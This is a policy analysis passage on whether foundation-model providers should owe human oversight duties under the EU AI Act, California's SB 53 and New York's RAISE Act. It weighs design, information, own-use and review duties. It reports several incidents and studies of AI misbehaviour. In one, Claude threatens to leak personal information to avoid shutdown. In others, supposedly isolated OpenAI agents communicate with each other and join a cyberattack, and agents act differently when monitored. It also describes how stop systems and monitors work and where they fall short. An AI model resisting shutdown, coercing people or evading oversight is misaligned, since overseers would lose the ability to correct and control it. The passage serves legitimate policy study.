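SB 53 mentions oversight but does not require it. A company's framework must cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers treated missing human oversight as part of the danger, but a developer can respond with automated monitoring or restrictions on what its agents can access, much as it can under the EU's Code of Practice.

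A company can still create an oversight duty for itself through its own framework. If a large developer fails to follow its framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises in its framework that engineers can halt its internal agents at any hour has to keep that promise. But it could also leave the promise out, or remove it later and publish its reasons.

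New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not require a person to oversee a model in use either.

These two laws would do little for the people overseeing a hiring tool. The harm from a tool that marked down every applicant over fifty would fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe. California's SB 53 does require developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and the software firm could read these. But the law has no equivalent of the EU duty to help downstream providers understand a model's capabilities and limitations, so it would give the firm no right to ask how often the model misreads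 a CV.

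## Should foundation-model providers have oversight duties?

People who argue about "oversight duties" for foundation-model providers often have different duties in mind. Providers are well placed to build controls into their models, warn customers about known failures, and oversee the agents they run themselves, but badly placed to check what each customer does with a model.

### Four possible duties

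A design duty would require the AI developer behind the supermarket chain's hiring tool to build features that let other people oversee its model. It might have to provide a command that cancels a task on its servers, or a record of everything an agent has done. The people using these features would still work for the software firm or the supermarket chain.

An information duty would require the developer to give downstream providers technical access and information, such as the model's error rate on Polish CVs or a month's notice before a new version replaces the old one. Articles 25 and 53 of the AI Act already contain a limited duty of this kind, so the debate is about how far to extend it.

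An own-use duty would apply when the developer runs the model for its own purposes, for example when its agents write software or take safety tests. Someone at the company would have to be able to follow what the agents are doing and stop them.

A review duty would require the developer's staff to check how customers use the model, perhaps by reading some of the hiring tool's rankings. A developer may have good reasons to refuse this, but those reasons do not excuse it from telling customers about failures it already knows of.

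### Context and control

A common objection to such duties is that a model's provider does not know how its customers will use it. The provider can't tell that a particular warehouse needs forklift drivers or that recruiters have three minutes for each file. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the AI Act too weak on agents, but it accepts part of this objection. It says that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone gives an agent particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting.

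This is a strong argument against a review duty but a weaker one against a design duty. A provider can build in general controls without knowing the purpose a model will serve, just as a carmaker can fit brakes without knowing where its customers will drive.

Teichmann assigns human oversight to the deployer because the deployer controls the workplace, but also uses three other principles to divide duties. Companies should prevent the harms they can foresee, bear costs in proportion to what they earn from AI, and do what they are capable of doing. Under the last principle, the developer of a closed model should explain how it works inside, because a customer who uses it over the internet cannot. Teichmann therefore wants developers to provide transparency and safety testing, but not human oversight of the finished system.

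However, a developer that runs its own agents controls the workplace as well as the model. In that case, Teichmann's argument for making the deployer responsible supports a duty covering the developer's own use of its agents.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies or halt a task on someone else's computer. Teichmann considers it impractical to hold the developer to some duties after release and would shift the burden to whoever uses the model.

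A software firm that runs its own copy of the model still has control after the developer has lost it. The firm can switch off its server, keep the old version for as long as it likes, and examine the model's internals. In some ways, its recruiters are easier to equip for oversight than those who depend on a closed model. The developer can also publish a single list of known failures for every user. But anyone who has the model's weights can try to remove the safeguards by training it further.

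*An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the negotiators by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, proposed controls before release to deal with this problem. Developers would first offer a model through "structured access", which limits how people can use, modify or copy it. They could publish the weights once a regulator was confident that they were managing the risks. This would give people time to find problems while somebody could still correct them, but it would also delay harmless models, and a regulator would have to decide how long to monitor each model.

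Stability AI, which develops open models, makes the opposite case in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. It argues that openness improves safety because researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" and ordinary developers can fix what they find. Both arguments have some force, since openness makes a model easier to understand and structured access makes it easier to stop.

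### The cost to small developers

Stability AI also objected that the European Parliament's 2023 text treated an independent researcher who improves an existing model the same as a corporation that releases a powerful new one. It thought a company with a well-resourced compliance department might be able to meet the duties, but the everyday developers who share thousands of open models could not.

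That text contained no human oversight duty for models, and such a duty could cost far more than documentation. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and illness, so a start-up with two employees could not do it.

*A law for foundation models*, a 2023 post on the OECD's AI policy site, added that giving every developer the same duties would benefit the market leaders, because they could comply most easily. It proposed limiting the duties to "systemic" models, which the European Commission would designate using criteria such as computing power and number of users. The final Act limits its systemic-risk duties in a similar way, and a new oversight duty could apply to the same class of models.

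*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports similar complaints from companies. It draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, and describes concerns about a disproportionate burden on smaller firms. The study had few participants and was supported by the German AI Association, so it is better evidence of companies' concerns than of compliance costs.

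An exemption for small developers can also shift compliance work to other small companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that if open-source developers are exempt, the firm that turns their model into a product may have to do that work instead. The hiring tool's maker gains little from its supplier's exemption if it then has to find the model's weaknesses itself.

A size or capability threshold therefore makes sense for an own-use duty, because the danger from a company's internal agents depends largely on what they can do. It makes less sense for an information duty, because even a modest model that misreads foreign certificates can cause applicants to miss out on jobs.

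### Existing duties and voluntary practice

A defender of the current law could argue that Article 55 is enough. It already requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and it lets them choose the method. A law that prescribed a particular stop button might be out of date within a year.

Gardhouse and colleagues reply that the rules give too little guidance. The Code of Practice covers loss of control but does not discuss specific measures such as model-level emergency stops. A careful company can use this freedom to find the best method, but a regulator has little basis in the rules for objecting when a company chooses a poor one.

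Companies have developed some oversight measures without a specific legal duty to do so. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system of the same name for halting the models the company uses in research. According to OpenAI, the system tracks research jobs across the company and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails.

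According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), when a job is marked for stopping, the computers that run the model refuse its next request to generate anything. Temporarily stored permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. The system covers all the company's frontier research jobs, while services for customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

Control Room shows that a developer running its own models can build a central stop function. However, 100 agents that each act every five seconds could take 700 more actions in the 35 seconds before they stop. Other AI models also monitor the jobs and can pause one without a person making the decision. Control Room therefore lets people oversee agents but does not ensure that they do.

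OpenAI is also letting four outside organisations, including the independent evaluator METR, assess its models' alignment and its monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. People would still have to monitor the models to know when to shut them down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

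These measures weaken the claim that an own-use duty would be impossible to meet, but they are less convincing as a reason to do without one. OpenAI strengthened its test security after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades were insufficient and the company had to pause training again in September.

A company also decides for itself whether it has kept a voluntary promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to "halt further development" when a model reaches the highest level of risk, until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July attack, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own limits. Fortune added that the framework is voluntary, although the AI Act requires leading developers to adopt such a policy.

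OpenAI supports more than voluntary measures. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues certain training runs. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States, based on what models can do. OpenAI does not ask for a specific duty of human oversight in either passage. A large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but OpenAI's support still makes it harder to argue that binding rules are unworkable.

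### What downstream firms cannot add

The main argument for a design duty is that some controls have to come from the developer. *A law for foundation models* made a similar point about the Commission's original proposal, which would have made companies building products on a model responsible for design choices they could not inspect.

A model's reaction to being stopped is one example. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to the emails of a fictional company. The model learned that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. A software firm cannot retrain a closed model to prevent this behaviour. The simulation does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, but it shows why a stop button may not be enough if the model can send emails before anyone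 presses it.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that some problems take less work to solve once, in the model, than separately in every product. Their example is preventing an agent from revealing sensitive training data. If 300 firms used a model without this protection, each would have to build its own filter, and some would do it badly.

Downstream firms can do more for themselves than one might conclude from this argument. In the comparison of Article 14's five abilities, the hiring tool's maker depended on the developer mainly for reliable explanations, advance warning of failures, and control over agents on the developer's servers. A design duty limited to those three needs would be easier to justify than one that copied all of Article 14.

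The Parliament raised a related argument about bargaining power in Recital 60g. The Ada Lovelace Institute opposed the Council's Article 4c for the same reason, because it feared that well-resourced developers could use a standard disclaimer to shift all responsibility to companies without the access or ability to manage the risks. Gardhouse and colleagues mention that American software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management to their users in this way.

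The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing cites Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, who warned that products designed for one version of an OpenAI model could suddenly break when OpenAI retrained the model. A large bank might negotiate notice of such changes, but a small software firm probably could not.

Developers could reply that customers can choose another supplier, and that Article 25 already requires a written agreement when a company supplies a model for a high-risk system. A multinational retailer may also have far more bargaining power than a small developer of open models. But a statutory minimum would protect whichever party is weaker, and customers could still negotiate for more. The minimum could, for example, require every commercial provider to announce new versions in advance and disclose known failures.

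### Agents that outpace their overseers

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a person can follow what the system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, and that these assumptions may not be true of AI agents. Agents can work faster than people can read, and several may work together.

The usual controls have limits here. An automatic cut-off works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it, and returning a system to an earlier state requires a safe earlier state. Even then, some effects can't be reversed. The supermarket chain can restore a deleted record, but it can't undo the effect of a rejection letter that an applicant has already read.

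A long series of small decisions can also be hard to oversee. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. No single sale would have alarmed a manager, but the shop had lost money by the end of the month. Anthropic later added better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

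The experiment illustrates why the place of use matters, and it undermines the idea that model providers should review their customers' agents. If an agent acts too fast for the shop's manager to review, a reviewer at the model provider would read no faster and would know less about what the goods should cost.

Speed is a better argument for a design duty. An agent could wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, stop at a spending limit, and keep a record for people to read later. The firm that builds the agent can often add these controls, but some require the model company's cooperation if the agent runs on that company's servers.

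Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that close oversight can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work on its own. How much such controls interfere depends on the task. The supermarket chain could hold rejection letters for a day with little inconvenience, but a purchasing agent could become useless if every order were held that long.

Agents also divide responsibility among more companies. An agent may use a calendar, a payment service and a search engine from three suppliers, none of which counts as a model or system provider under the Act. If the agent invites the wrong applicants to interviews, the fault could lie with the model, the calendar or the instructions. A duty on the model provider alone would cover only some of these possible causes.

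Even if the model company supplies better controls, the deployer may not use them. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring system providers to specify oversight measures, but not clearly requiring deployers to carry them out. This reading is debatable, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and refers to deployers implementing the provider's measures.

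### Failures inside the developer

Some failures happen before a model has any customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and joined in an attack on another company during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

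No recruiter, software firm or supermarket chain was using the model in this case, so the argument that oversight belongs to the organisation using the model makes the developer responsible. A developer could argue that better containment would have been more useful than another person watching a screen, and for a fast attack this may well be true. But if containment fails, somebody needs the authority and the means to stop the agents.

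Whether the AI Act covers internal use depends partly on the model. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties under the recital. The recital also excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

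A developer whose most capable model is already on sale in the EU therefore probably cannot avoid Article 55 just because its own staff were using the model when something went wrong. It is less clear whether Article 55 covers a model that has never been released. The article mentions risks from development, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a company must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. But this notice does not give anyone the power to stop the model's agents.

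OpenAI has accepted that the rules cover some of its internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, mainly covers released models. But it also applies "in some cases internally", to risks from models circumventing oversight. This does not settle what EU law requires, because SB 53 expressly mentions the same internal risk and OpenAI may have had that law in mind.

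Even where the Act applies to a developer's internal use of its own system, the human oversight duty in Article 14 would cover that use only if the system were high-risk, for example if the developer used its own hiring tool to rank its job applicants.

### Proposals for reform

Most proposals to strengthen the rules for model providers do not mention human oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the EU to adopt the Parliament's Article 28b in full and add to it. Independent assessors would check foundation models before release, and developers would have to tell the authorities when they began large training runs. The institute did not recommend a duty for people to oversee a model in use.

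Its proposal for complaints comes closest. Users who access a model through the developer's servers could report serious risks, and the developer would have to fix the problem or, if it couldn't, inform the authorities. Someone at the developer would need the power to act. But the process would start only after a user noticed something wrong, so it would not replace an overseer.

*A law for foundation models* likewise supported duties to identify risks, test models and document them. It suggested mandatory incident reports for systemic models but did not propose that providers appoint human overseers.

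Stability AI wanted to exempt many open models from Article 28b, but it would have kept the general principles in Article 4a, including human agency and oversight, for those that companies released commercially for lower-risk uses. Its amendment would also have removed the wording under which model providers complied with the principles through Articles 28 to 28b. Although its paper asked for lighter rules, the proposal would therefore have tied the oversight principle more directly to models than the Parliament's text did. The standard would still have been "best efforts", and the principle's definition would still have referred to AI systems.

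More recent proposals focus on how to divide responsibility. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to define liability along the whole value chain, and they suggest a voluntary repository of reference information about general-purpose models. They also call for "unified oversight structures" in their summary, but they seem to mean supervision by authorities.

Gardhouse and colleagues come closer to proposing a human oversight duty. They criticise the Code for lacking model-level emergency stops and argue that downstream companies need technical means to monitor or override agents. But they mainly recommend pooling information at the AI Office, monitoring agents continuously after release, and giving regulators more expertise. They do not propose requiring model providers to appoint human overseers.

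### Testing the four duties

| Duty | Is it feasible? | Can an authority enforce it? | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes on the developer's servers, only partly for downloaded models | Yes, by testing the controls | Large for agents, small for models that only produce scores |
| Information | Yes, for failures the developer knows about | Partly | Moderate, if the downstream firm uses the information |
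| Own use | Yes for large developers, at a considerable cost | Partly | Possibly very large, but uncertain |
| Review | Only for samples, alerts and complaints | Poorly | Small for ordinary errors |

If the law described a result instead of a technology, a design duty would be the easiest to check. The law could require providers to be able to cancel any task on their servers within a set time and return a list of the actions already taken. An inspector could start 100 tasks, cancel them all and count how many continued. Requiring models to be "appropriately overseeable" would bring back the vagueness of the Parliament's Article 4a.

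For models that users download, the law could require the developer to provide instructions for stopping the model safely and a way to record its actions, but the developer could not make anyone use them.

An information duty would add little work for a provider that already has the test results. The AI Office could compare the documents a provider gives the authorities with those it gives its customers, and ask why a known weakness is missing from the customers' documents. Protecting trade secrets would sometimes be a good reason, but it is a poor reason to withhold an error rate, which reveals little about how the provider built its model.

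The Office could not easily find failures that nobody had looked for. If the developer had never tested Polish CVs, it could truthfully answer that it had no figures. The law could help fill such gaps by giving downstream firms access to test the model, but the firms would need staff to run the tests.

An own-use duty would be expensive. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). For a project with €100 million in computing costs, that would add roughly €20 million, not counting staff. A company that runs thousands of capable agents can probably afford it, which is another reason to confine the duty to the largest developers.

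An authority could test part of this duty with an unannounced drill, in which an inspector timed how long the company took to find and halt a chosen group of agents. It would be harder to judge whether the people monitoring the agents understood what they were watching. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may behave well when they expect monitoring and differently when they do not, so a lack of alerts might be misleading.

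The AI Office would also need enough experts to run such tests, because an own-use duty that nobody could inspect would add little to the promises companies already make. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. METR had 30, and it focuses almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The EU office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the British government's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000.

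A general duty to review how customers use a model fails mainly because of scale. If a developer handles 100 million requests a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, reviewing them all would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour shifts. About 21 people could check one request in every 10,000, but on average they would see fewer than one of the supermarket's nine thousand applications.

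The reviewers would also read strangers' CVs, medical questions and business plans. Many customers would object, and data protection law would limit what the developer could do with the material. An authority could count the reviews but would learn little about their quality from the number, as with a recruiter who approves a file every four seconds.

A narrower duty could still work. The developer's staff could examine automatic alerts about serious misuse, such as an attempt to attack a hospital's computers, and respond to complaints of the kind the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed. There would be few such cases, and the developer could help by, for example, cutting off an account or repairing the model. The supermarket chain would still be responsible for checking whether an applicant deserved an interview.
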